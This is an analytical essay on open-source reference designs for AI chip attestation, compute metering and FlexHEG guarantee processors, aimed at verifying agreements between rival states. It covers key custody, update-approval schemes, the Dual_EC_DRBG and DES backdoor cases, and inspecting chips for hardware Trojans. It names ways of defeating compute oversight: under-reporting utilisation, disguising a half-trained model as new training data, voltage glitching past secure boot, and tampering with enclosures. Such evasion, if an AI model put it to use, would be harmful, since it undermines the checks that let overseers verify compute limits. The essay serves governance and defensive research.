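# Open-source reference designs for AI chip governance and trust between rival states

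## What attestation and metering do, and what it means to publish their design

AI chips are processors that specialise in the matrix arithmetic behind machine learning. Developers train the most capable AI systems on clusters of thousands of them. These clusters are expensive, use a lot of power and are hard to hide, so many proposals for governing AI start from the chips. This approach, called compute governance, ties legal duties to the amount of computing used to develop a system, because a regulator can measure computing more easily than it can judge an algorithm or a dataset. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties, once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

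That number needs to be checked, but nobody can do that yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's rules with the UK's voluntary scheme and a since-revoked US reporting order, and found that all three relied on developers' self-reported figures.

The chips could do some of the checking, and proposals for this repeatedly include two functions, attestation and metering. Attestation is a chip's signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. Metering is a tamper-resistant record of how much computation a chip or cluster has done. Both depend on a root of trust, a small block of hardware and startup code that must be correct for any later security check to be reliable.

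If two rival states are to rely on such hardware, they have to settle who may see how it works. One option is to publish a reference implementation, a complete, working design that anyone can build from or check a product against. The other is the normal practice of chip vendors, who keep the design proprietary and ask customers to trust the result. The choice depends on how much more a rival can verify when the design is open, whether openness helps attackers, and whether any vendor would build the design.

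### Attestation, step by step

Call the party whose computing is under scrutiny the prover, and the party doing the checking the verifier. Say the prover runs a data centre and the verifier is an inspectorate in another country. The exchange then goes like this:

1. The verifier sends the chip a large random number that it has never used before. Without this challenge the operator could record one honest answer and replay it for years.
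2. The chip measures its software. To measure, in this trade, means to compute a hash: a short fingerprint of a file, typically 256 bits long, which comes out completely different if even one bit of the file changes. The measuring begins at power-on. The root of trust hashes the first piece of firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) before running it, that piece hashes the next, and so on up the stack.
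3. The chip signs the hashes and the random number together, using a private key that sits inside the chip and that, in a sound design, no software can read out.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the matching public key. It also needs to know that the key belongs to a real chip and not to a program on somebody's laptop, so the chip supplies a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for that key. The manufacturer's signing key usually has a certificate of its own from a higher key, and the chain ends at a root key that the verifier already trusts.
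5. The verifier looks up the hashes in its list of acceptable software.

Secrecy first causes trouble at the fifth step. A hash identifies a file without revealing what the file does. If only the vendor has the source code, a foreign verifier learns that the chip is running version 4.2 of some software, but has never read that software's source. Publishing the source partly solves this problem. The verifier still needs binary equivalence, meaning proof that the software on the device was built from the source code its experts inspected.

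Publishing the design does not remove the limits of attestation. The hash describes the software as the chip loaded it, so it does not change if an attacker exploits a bug to alter the program while it runs. A corrupted root of trust can also sign any hash, and there is no lower layer to detect a false one.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, write that some versions of the relevant features are already common in AI chips because customers want them for ordinary cybersecurity. Their two examples are secure boot, which stops a chip from starting unauthorised firmware, and Confidential Computing, which shields a workload even from the machine's owner. But commercial security mostly has to stop thieves and prying cloud staff. A state that owns the chips, keeps them in its own building and has decided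 to cheat is much harder to defend against. For that case, Baker and colleagues see unsolved technical problems and security challenges severe enough that insecure chips may need replacing.

### Metering, with the arithmetic

A verifier who knows what software ran still does not know how much of it ran. Take a cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second (roughly the peak of an NVIDIA H100 in 16-bit arithmetic). Suppose they run for 30 days at 40% utilisation, which means that on average the chips achieve 40% of their peak. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so:

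10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations.

That is just over the EU's threshold, and a very small lie would bring it under. Reporting 38% utilisation instead of 40% would lower the total to 9.85 × 10^24, and leaving 400 of the 10,000 chips out of the declaration would lower it to 9.95 × 10^24.

Some of the four inputs are harder to trust than others. The peak rate is a property of the chip model that anyone can look up or test, but chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the parties have to agree which number format counts. Measuring the duration requires a clock that the operator cannot stop or turn back. Utilisation most needs a meter, because it depends on the software, changes from minute to minute, and only the operator can see it. In practice, a good meter would count operations directly, and that count would replace rate, utilisation and running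 time. The clock would then only mark the start and end of the accounting period.

Metering cannot establish how many chips a state has, because a meter inside one chip cannot detect other chips that nobody declared. Baker and colleagues' framework separates the task of confirming that declared uses of computing are true from the task of finding undeclared uses in hidden data centres or hidden collections of chips. Metering helps almost entirely with the first task. For the second, states would need other tools, such as chip registries, inspections or intelligence work.

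A total also doesn't show what the operations were for. A count of 1.04 × 10^25 could be one training run above the threshold or ten runs well below it, and a verifier can't tell which without knowing what software produced the count. A useful meter reading is therefore a form of attestation, in which the chip signs the count along with the software's hash and the verifier's fresh challenge.

No such meter is in use. Ansari classifies on-chip metering as still requiring research and development, meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari also describes three ways to build it.

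The cheapest metering design reuses the performance counters already in chips such as the H100, which track arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power, among other things. Ansari considers this the weakest approach against a determined adversary, because chipmakers intended the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. A second design, by Petrie, scatters small security blocks across the chip, each with its own usage allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Ten thousand blocks of under 40,000 transistors each would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The redundancy is attractive, but no single tamper-proof boundary protects the blocks. The third design, the FlexHEG proposal, relies on one guarantee processor, an added chip that monitors the accelerator from inside a sealed enclosure. This is easier to harden physically but creates a single point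 of failure.

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the feature, and that it would then take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have it. Nobody has prototyped this hardware, so the upper end seems safer to plan around.

### Who distrusts whom

Suppose a rival state reads meters on the chips in another state's data centres. The inspected state has to worry that the meters might also leak model weights or code to the rival, or let the rival switch the chips off in a crisis. The rival has to worry that the inspected state has tampered with the meters and that the reports are false. Baker and colleagues turn these worries into two requirements for any verification scheme, confidentiality for the inspected state and effectiveness against a state determined to hide a violation.

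The more of a workload a device can observe, the harder it is to fool, but the more dangerous it is to have on the premises. An open design lets the prover look for hidden channels and off-switches. It also lets the verifier look for ways the prover could cheat, but the prover can look for them too.

Ansari argues that the right standard for the hardware is tamper evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state with enough time and good enough laboratories can presumably open any chip, so the aim is to make sure that doing so leaves marks an inspector would find.

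How much of this matters depends on what the hardware is used for. In export control, only the exporting government has to trust the device, because the buyer can choose not to buy the chip. The government wants to know where its chips have gone and what they are doing, but, as Ansari points out, export controls provide no way to find out after the sale. Hardware could provide one, and the Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. According to Baker and colleagues, a government that could verify how customers use exported chips could avoid sweeping bans on whole countries, which might let American companies and others in the supply chain earn more while still meeting the bans' security aims.

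The targeted government may well not welcome such a device. After Washington tightened its chip restrictions again on 16 November 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the US controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. A device brought into China to enforce those controls would be seen the same way from the start.

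In an agreement between rivals, each state has to prove its own compliance and verify the other's. Both the state whose companies designed the device and the state whose companies did not must be able to trust it. This is much harder to achieve than the trust of one side, and it is the case where publishing the design can help most.

The United States and China have begun a dialogue on AI, but no agreement of this kind is in sight. They held their first talks on AI in September 2026, as part of an existing series of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a Washington summit later that month, the two presidents established a US-China dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to meet again by November, and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that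 the White House did not define an incident, and quotes its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Taiwanese daily UDN said in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November, but no report of its outcome has surfaced.

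According to public accounts, these exchanges cover incident reports, testing models before release, and human control. They don't cover verification hardware, so they give no sign that either government has endorsed or rejected an open design for it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, work on the two-sided case is preparation for now. Development takes several years, which is some reason to think about the design before anyone needs it.

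### What there is to publish

A vendor who calls a chip "open" may have published any of several quite different things.

| Layer | What it contains | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A description of functions, interfaces and message formats | Judge whether a chip that followed it would do the job |
| RTL | The human-readable source code from which a chip's circuits are generated | Simulate the logic, and search it for errors and back doors |
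| Firmware | The source code of the low-level software on the chip | Read it, compile it, and compare the hash with the one a chip attests |
| Layout | The geometric drawing of each layer, as the factory receives it | Check it against the RTL, and compare it with images of a finished chip |
| Manufacturing process | The factory's recipes, materials and tolerances | Look for production steps that could weaken or alter the circuits |
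| Test results | Measurements of finished chips, including attempts to break them | Repeat the tests on other chips |

When people speak of open hardware, they usually mean published register-transfer-level (RTL) code. Publishing it is valuable, but software tools must still turn the RTL into a layout, and a factory must turn the layout into silicon. At either stage, someone could insert a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to the circuits. Baker and colleagues list checking a scan of a chip's layout against the published code as an open research problem. Until that works at scale, a state can learn the chip's intended design from the RTL, but not whether the chip in the data centre matches it.

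The lower layers are also harder to publish, partly because even a willing chip designer may have no right to release them. A layout normally includes components that the factory supplies under a confidentiality agreement, and the process recipes are among the factory's most valuable secrets.

The design of each layer can be public, open to inspection by agreement, or secret. Anyone may read a public design, including academics, third countries and attackers, and the release cannot be undone. Under inspection by agreement, named experts from the other state read the design on terms both sides have negotiated, perhaps in a guarded room without copying. If the design is secret, the verifier has only the word of the vendor or of a laboratory the vendor has hired.

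Inspection lets the rival state check the design while the vendor keeps its secrets, but an inspector who finds a flaw may save it for an attack without telling the chip's other users. Public release gives everyone the chance to find the same flaw, so whether it is safer than inspection depends on whether attackers or defenders are quicker.

A vendor could also combine these regimes in one product by publishing the RTL and firmware of a small security block, opening the block's layout to inspectors, and keeping the accelerator around it entirely secret. Baker and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind. They call for highly vetted, open-source designs for the security functions alone, and list getting those designs into the leading AI chips as a separate task.

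### Why an open design still needs secret keys

A chip's design can be published without revealing the secret that attestation depends on. That secret is a private key, different for each chip, which is loaded into the chip or generated there during manufacture and does not appear in the published files. This follows a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the machine, so long as the enemy does not have the key.

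Publishing the design doesn't settle who holds the several keys it depends on. The verifier fears that whoever controls the manufacturer's certificate key will certify a program as a real chip, since that program can report whatever its owner wants. Whoever controls the key that authorises firmware updates can replace the harmless published code with code that spies, which is what the prover fears. Even if both states studied the design for years and found nothing wrong with it, whichever of them has a hold over the company with the keys could still use them against the other.

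Someone can know the full design of Petrie's security blocks without being able to control the chips that contain them. As Ansari describes them, the blocks hold only public keys, fixed permanently in the silicon, and use them to check the signature on each new licence. The issuer keeps the private key, so a chip's owner who knew the position of every transistor still couldn't issue a licence, and the chip would stop when its allowance ran out.

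One remedy is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action, as Baker and colleagues suggest. They also recommend caution with verification mechanisms that double as enforcement tools. Cryptography can enforce joint approval by splitting a signing key so that both states must take part to produce a valid signature. Whether this protects the prover depends on what the chip does when no signature arrives. Splitting the key works well for firmware updates, because neither state can change the code without the other's agreement, and the old version keeps running if they disagree. It is a poor fit for licences that expire, since a state could shut down its rival's data centres by withholding its half of the signature.

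## FlexHEG: a proposal for a fully open governance processor

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a proposed governance device with secret keys and a design anyone could inspect. David Dalrymple, a researcher better known as Davidad, had the original idea and developed it with James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann. A memo and an interim report came out in August 2024. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, commissioned three longer reports, which came out in April 2025.

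Within one country, an auditor or a cloud provider can inspect a developer's work in confidence and report only whether it broke the rules. Two rival states would struggle to find anyone they both trust to do this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) proposes that hardware next to the AI chip do this checking instead. Both states would then have to trust the hardware, so the proposal requires a fully open and auditable design.

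### The processor, the enclosure and the Interlock

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that accompanies an AI accelerator or a group of them. It reads the accelerator's inputs and outputs and can encrypt and sign them. For each piece of work, it issues a signed receipt covering the inputs and what the accelerator did with them. Guarantee processors can then combine receipts and remove detail. For example, receipts for X, Y and Z operations on three chips become one receipt for X + Y + Z operations. That receipt then becomes a signed statement that the model took fewer operations than the agreed limit, which is all the rival state would see.

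The processor also has to be fast enough to redo some of the accelerator's work as a spot check. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, the equivalent of one of that chip's 192 main processing units.

A secure enclosure around both chips stops the prover from stealing the keys or feeding the guarantee processor false data. How strong it has to be depends on what the state is promising. Tamper evidence is enough to prove what the chips did in the past, because an inspector can find the broken enclosure afterwards. A promise about future use needs more protection, since the state might openly break its promise and cut off the guarantee processor. The enclosure then has to detect the intrusion and disable the accelerator before the intruder gets further. Petrie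 and Aarne describe a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone drills through it. To disable the chip, they consider capacitors that overload its circuits, one-way fuses throughout the silicon, and nanothermite, a reactive material that would destroy the chip with heat.

All this has to work around a chip that gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the top physical-security rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware, and no public report of anyone breaking them. But they think state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they cannot estimate how much an attack would cost per device. A high cost might be enough to deter a secret training run, which would require opening thousands of casings, but a spy who wants to steal a model may need to open only one.

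The guarantee processor's position determines how easily the prover can feed it false readings. A monitor outside the accelerator's data path depends on what other components pass to it. Petrie and Aarne prefer an arrangement called the Interlock, which puts a component on that path so that all data and instructions have to go through it. The Interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so a vendor could keep the accelerator's design secret while the device that monitors it is completely open. This removes one of the vendor's main reasons to refuse the arrangement.

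The closer the Interlock sits to the accelerator's core, the more traffic it must handle. An NVIDIA H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes per second with the wider network. At roughly 75 operations per byte, encrypting the memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's capacity, compared with 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for the network.

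Petrie and Aarne favour the network end, specifically the network interface controller (NIC), which companies other than the accelerator's maker can replace. Amazon, for example, already uses its own. But a NIC doesn't carry the NVLink traffic between neighbouring chips. To check the work those chips do, it would have to read the accelerator's memory from outside, and a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake those reads.

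An Interlock could also distinguish one large training run from ten small ones, which plain metering can't do. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each Interlock keeps a log with a separate line for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. Chips send this log along with their data, and the receiving Interlock keeps the higher figure for each chip. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. A single running total would count A's work twice, giving 5,000. With separate lines, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in all. A log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange.

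A developer could still stop at the limit, save the half-trained model and bring it back disguised as new training data. One defence is to admit large amounts of outside data only if somebody recorded its hash months earlier. With a cap of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 in stages would take more than two years.

### A firmware update or custom hardware

Petrie and Aarne compare several ways of adding these functions to accelerators. Reprogramming processors that the chips already contain takes the least effort, while designing new processors is the most secure option.

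| Option | What changes | Who has to cooperate | Stated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware only | New code on processors already in the accelerator | The chip vendor, who must sign the code | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Relies on the limited security of existing chips |
| Retrofitted hardware | An added or replaced part, such as the NIC | Data-centre operators, and probably the vendor | 2–4 years if integration is easy | An attacker can more easily detach it |
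| Integrated hardware | A guarantee processor on the accelerator's board or chip | The vendor, throughout the design | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips | Comes late, and cannot reach chips already sold |

The long range for integrated hardware is the sum of two rough estimates. Vendors might need one to four years to add the feature to all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier, based on Epoch AI's figures for past NVIDIA generations. If a vendor began in January 2027, the changeover would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. The group had wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for this decade, but integrated hardware can no longer meet that date.

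Petrie and Aarne give one budget, $10 million to $100 million, for an outside group to develop a version with a tamper-evident enclosure, a NIC-based Interlock and automated checks. They do not price the firmware route or the integrated one separately. Their labour estimates for the parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, including 10 to 40 for designing the open guarantee processor but not counting the work of putting the parts together.

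Firmware has the advantage of working on chips that are already in data centres, but it benefits least from openness. The new code could be public, but it would run on a proprietary processor, and an outside auditor would find it hard to confirm that the processor executes the code faithfully. An attacker with physical access can also make an unprotected chip accept forged firmware by applying a jolt of voltage just as secure boot checks the vendor's signature.

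### Why the group wants everything open

To an accelerator's owner, a processor that reads everything entering and leaving the chip looks like a spying device. The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) tries to address this fear by proposing source code that the owner can read and compile. The device would send nothing out without the owner's permission and review, and it would work in a data centre with no outside connection. The verifier and third countries could audit the same code.

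Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also argue that a patient, open process with expert review would probably produce much more secure chips than commercial development does. They reason that commercial chipmakers cut security testing to release products sooner, and that buyers are poorly equipped to notice. The chipmakers also design against weaker attackers than a hostile state. Aarne and Petrie would build on non-profit open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. They admit that such projects usually have little money, but governments or philanthropists could fund them.

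This seems right about commercial incentives, but it is partly an argument for more time and money. A proprietary project with a generous budget and no release date would get some of the same benefit, though it couldn't offer review by people the vendor didn't choose.

Openness also has drawbacks, some of which Petrie and Aarne acknowledge. One of their simpler ideas is a classifier that infers from power use, memory patterns and network traffic whether a workload breaks the rules. It works best if the developer doesn't know how it classifies workloads, because once its code is public, a developer can adjust a forbidden workload until it passes.

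Makers of secure enclosures have a similar problem, because they commonly rely on secrecy. Petrie and Aarne describe hardware security as favouring the attacker more than cryptography does, and publishing the position of every sensor would presumably help an attacker further. The reports call for full openness without showing that an enclosure would stay secure if its design were published, so the case for openness is stronger for the processor than for the enclosure.

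The guarantee processor also gives attackers a new target, and it has extensive access to the accelerator. In their interim report, Petrie and colleagues propose to limit this risk with the simplest possible design, thorough testing and regular updates.

### Protecting the owner from future firmware

An owner can't learn from today's source code what next month's update will do. In *flexHEG*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Davidad goes further than requiring readable code and says the owner should be safe from covert surveillance and interference with data "regardless of any future updates to its firmware". Governments would control only availability, meaning which computations the hardware can run, and only through policies they had disclosed.

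This protection would have to come from something that an update can't change. One candidate is a data diode, a physical link that carries data in only one direction. Rule updates and satellite signals for checking the chip's location could come in through it, but no software could send anything back. The verifier would therefore learn nothing until the owner carried a signed statement out by some other path, which would at least let the owner inspect it.

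Davidad also wants each update to be able to restrict all later ones irreversibly. The states could then promise, for instance, that no future rule would make chips report to an authority. Enforcing that promise would require a permanent bottom layer of firmware and a formal language that can precisely define "reporting to an authority". Petrie and colleagues, including Davidad, concluded in 2025 that such irreversible restrictions are most likely infeasible in early versions. The permanent layer would have to be correct from the start because nobody could repair it.

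Their substitute is to use the devices only for verification, without forced updates. An owner who dislikes an update can decline it, and the chip's signed statements show which version it is running. This gives up automatic enforcement, but I expect a suspicious state would accept it far more readily, because a rival could do no more than complain if the state declined an update.

### Three routes to a design that both blocs accept

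Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with a stopgap standard built from existing technology, and they describe three routes to a permanent one.

Adapting an existing design is the quickest approach. Experts from each side would review a finished security module, and its makers would have to explain every design choice. But commercial modules are often closely integrated with the rest of a vendor's proprietary chip, so other manufacturers can't easily copy just the security functions.

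Designing a new device together takes longer, but both sides can agree at the start on which attacks it must withstand. Each can also object to a suspicious choice before it becomes part of the product.

States that can't manage either could build redundant designs. Each bloc designs and manufactures its own guarantee processor to a common specification. Everything passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A back door in one is then useless unless the other has the same one. Countries outside both blocs could rely on the device too, as long as they believe the blocs aren't colluding.

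However, something has to compare the processors' outputs, and both blocs have to trust the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. Redundancy also lets a bloc sabotage its rival's computing by making its own processor disagree. Three processors with a two-thirds vote would reduce that risk, if both blocs could agree on a third manufacturer.

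Duplication also costs money. Aarne and Petrie give the example of overhead rising from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. On a $30,000 accelerator, that would mean $3,000 of security hardware instead of $1,500, or an extra $15 million for a cluster of 10,000. They don't think this rules the design out. But in their technical report, they roughly estimate that developers might tolerate an overhead of 1–2% in ordinary conditions, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level backing, so a redundant design at 10% would need strong government support.

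Aarne and Petrie think that existing designs will often do for the processor's logic and firmware, because reviewers can check a finished design. They can even use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit or program meets its specification for every possible input. Nobody can write a comparable proof for a casing, since nobody has a complete list of the drills, lasers and chemicals an attacker might use. Aarne and Petrie therefore lean towards a new joint design for the physical defences.

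Davidad is more hopeful about the casing. Every volume has a surface and signals weaken with distance, so he thinks it should be possible to list every way information could escape and mask each one with noise. Still, he too regards physical security as less certain than software security.

The blocs could also build the enclosures for each other's chips. Bloc A would have a strong incentive to make bloc B's enclosures hard to open. Building each other's guarantee processors would be dangerous, though, because A could plant a flaw that lets it restrict B's chips.

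### Weaknesses that survive publication

Aarne and Petrie themselves raise the best objection to an open design, that a designer can publish everything and still hide a weakness. They mention Dual_EC_DRBG and the Data Encryption Standard (DES), two American encryption standards in which people have suspected the National Security Agency (NSA) of hiding weaknesses. The two cases show different things about what publication can achieve.

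Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST published in 2006. Its specification included two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the multiplier from the result. The generator keeps a secret number s. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ, then replaces s with the x-coordinate of sP.

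Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. From one output, that person can try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits and so recover sQ. Multiplying by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. A little more output shows which guess was right, and from then on every "random" number is predictable, including any encryption keys made from them.

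Researchers at Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007, so publication did help. But no one could tell from the specification whether anyone knew d. NIST dropped the generator in 2014, after press reports about the NSA's role.

Aarne and Petrie reply that the parties should justify each design choice to one another in detail. This would probably have worked for Dual_EC_DRBG. A reviewer would have asked where Q came from, and an honest designer could have generated Q from a public phrase by a fixed procedure, so nobody would know d.

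DES is a harder case for them. When the standard came out in 1977, critics could see at once that its 56-bit key was short. They also suspected a back door in its substitution tables, whose design principles IBM and the NSA kept secret. Around 1990, academic cryptographers published a method of attack that the tables resisted unusually well. IBM's designers had known of the method in the 1970s and kept it secret, because explaining the tables would have revealed it.

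Rivals designing a chip together could easily face the same problem. A state that knows a secret attack may want to propose a defence, but under Aarne and Petrie's rule it would have to explain why, which would reveal the attack. If it stays silent, the device remains vulnerable to anyone else who finds the same method. Joint justification should catch many planted flaws, but it gives neither state a reason to share its best knowledge of how to break chips. Aarne and Petrie expect subtle flaws to be even harder to spot in physical defences, where the science is less mature.

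### Who may change the rules

The firmware contains the rules that a flexHEG device checks or enforces, so whoever approves updates can change them. Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement requires joint approval, but tries to keep expiring rules from giving each signatory an off-switch:

- A few major states or blocs act as approvers. The manufacturer puts their public keys into each device, and new rules need all their signatures, so every approver has a veto.
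- Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, for example three months, and the device locks if nothing replaces it. Without an expiry date, owners could stay on old rules indefinitely.
- A smaller share of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current rules. A veto then blocks the change while the data centres keep running.

The size of that smaller share is hard to choose. If one signature is enough, a state can agree to stricter rules in public, secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in some of its data centres. If an extension needs two of three approvers, any two can threaten to withhold their signatures until the third gives in. This threat is most serious when it comes from a state that has already found a way round the mechanism on its own chips, because a lockdown would stop only its rivals' chips.

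Chips could report which version they run and block a return to an earlier version, but a cheater might claim that missing chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so that the approver can't secretly issue two conflicting signatures. They leave the details to further research.

Voting is the main alternative to a universal veto. If a change needs six votes out of nine, a state or group must hold four to block it. A major state with fewer votes would risk a rule that slows down the type of chip it mainly uses, so Aarne and Petrie expect such states to insist on a veto. Vetoes would let the approver least worried about a danger block any rule that addresses it.

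This seems hard to reconcile with Davidad's wish for policy updates as often as every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency, because rival governments rarely agree on anything that fast. He also wants a quorum to be able to change the quorum, so it is important that no state can lose its veto without signing it away.

To lower the stakes, the device would return to a modest, permanent baseline when the rules expired. The baseline would still allow small computations, and no government could revoke it. But nobody could force owners to patch a security flaw in the baseline, and Aarne and Petrie think early devices probably won't be able to include a permanent baseline.

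### What exists so far

The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set the end of 2025 as the target for convincing prototypes. It rated the component technologies from level 2 to level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, with level 7 as the goal. It also predicted that one or more funders would soon open a funding call.

The hardware in the group's reports is much more modest than the proposal. The interim report describes work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, with open hardware and software, for under $5,000 a unit. Most of the cost would be the AI processor, and Petrie and colleagues did not intend the device to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could also cite a prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power use from outside.

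None of the five publications describes a complete flexHEG device, which would have a guarantee processor on the data path and an enclosure that resists tampering by a state.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has called for a public research programme to develop this kind of hardware in the open. Even the top of Petrie and Aarne's $10 million to $100 million range is small compared with the cost of a frontier data centre. Cooperation may be harder to get than money, since an outside team can design an open processor but needs the companies that make and run accelerators to install it.

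## Checking a manufactured chip against its published design

Suppose two rival states have agreed on an open guarantee processor, and experts on both sides have read every line of its RTL. When a factory delivers the chips, each state still has to check whether they contain the circuits its experts approved.

### From source code to silicon

Several parties handle a chip design between RTL and the finished product. Synthesis software first translates the RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. Other software then arranges the gates and draws the wires to produce the layout. This software uses standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as an inverter, which the factory supplies in a process design kit. The factory turns the layout into masks, the stencils it uses to print each layer onto silicon. The chip is then packaged, tested and delivered.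 As many as ten parties may get access to it during these last steps, according to *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from the cryptocurrency research company Flashbots.

| Stage | What somebody could alter | What a reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Tampered software could add gates that the RTL does not contain | The netlist, and a tool that proves it equivalent to the RTL |
| Layout | A designer, or a supplier of ready-made blocks, could add or change circuits | The layout and the factory's design kit |
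| Transfer and masks | An intruder could swap cells in the file, or a technician could edit a mask | The approved layout, and images of finished chips |
| Fabrication | The factory could change circuits or the chemistry of single transistors | Images that show individual transistors |
| Packaging and delivery | Someone could substitute another chip, or keep a copy of its secret key | Sealed shipments, and proof that the key originated inside the chip |

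A state that has the files can do the first two checks on its own computers, but it has to examine a physical object for every check from the masks onwards.

Imaging a chip cannot show whether someone has copied its key. A manufacturer that generates keys elsewhere and loads them into the chips can keep copies and impersonate any chip it has sold. Flashbots therefore rules out this practice and prefers a chip that generates its own key from electrical noise, ideally after the chip has reached inspectors or the buyer. The chip's random-number generator then becomes an obvious target for sabotage.

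### Why nobody can hash a chip

Hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang built an open-source laptop called Novena with his colleague Sean Cross, and the work made him more suspicious of hardware. In *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, an essay on his blog bunniestudios, he calls open hardware "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", meaning that he has no inherent reason to trust either.

He contrasts chips with software. Once experts have reviewed a program, anyone can compute the hash of their own copy just before running it and confirm that it matches the reviewed version. Chips have no equivalent check, because inspecting every transistor in a modern chip normally requires taking it apart, after which it can't be used. Attestation doesn't solve this problem, since a corrupted chip can sign any hash.

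Huang compromised in Betrusted, a secure messaging device, by using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose owner configures its circuits after manufacture. The configuration is a file, so people can inspect and hash it. The owner can also shuffle where each function sits on the chip, so a saboteur in the factory can't know which cells to corrupt. But the design of the FPGA's silicon is still closed. Huang's more recent Baochip-1x, a small processor made on a 22-nanometre process, is custom silicon with mostly public RTL.

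His phrase about open and closed hardware is too strong if taken literally. He is more measured in bunniestudios' *Supply Chain Security Talk*, where he calls open source "necessary but not sufficient" for trust. Without a published or shared design, inspectors could only compare chips with one another, and they would miss a Trojan that the factory had put in all of them.

### The red team and the blue team

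In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well inspectors could compare a manufactured chip with its design. They used four chips from progressively newer manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the group had both the physical chips and their layouts.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so one of them, Moos, changed the layout files instead. This made each real chip appear to contain ten unauthorised alterations. In four places the chip had a working cell where the layout showed only filler, and in six it had a different cell from the one in the layout. The blue team, which inspected the chips, didn't know what had changed or where.

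The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, then used a scanning electron microscope to photograph the lowest layer, which contains the transistors. Software joined the images, lined them up with the layout and cut out each cell. It searched for added cells by looking among the filler for vias, the small metal plugs that connect layers and appear as bright dots. It checked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference image of a cell with the same label.

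| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

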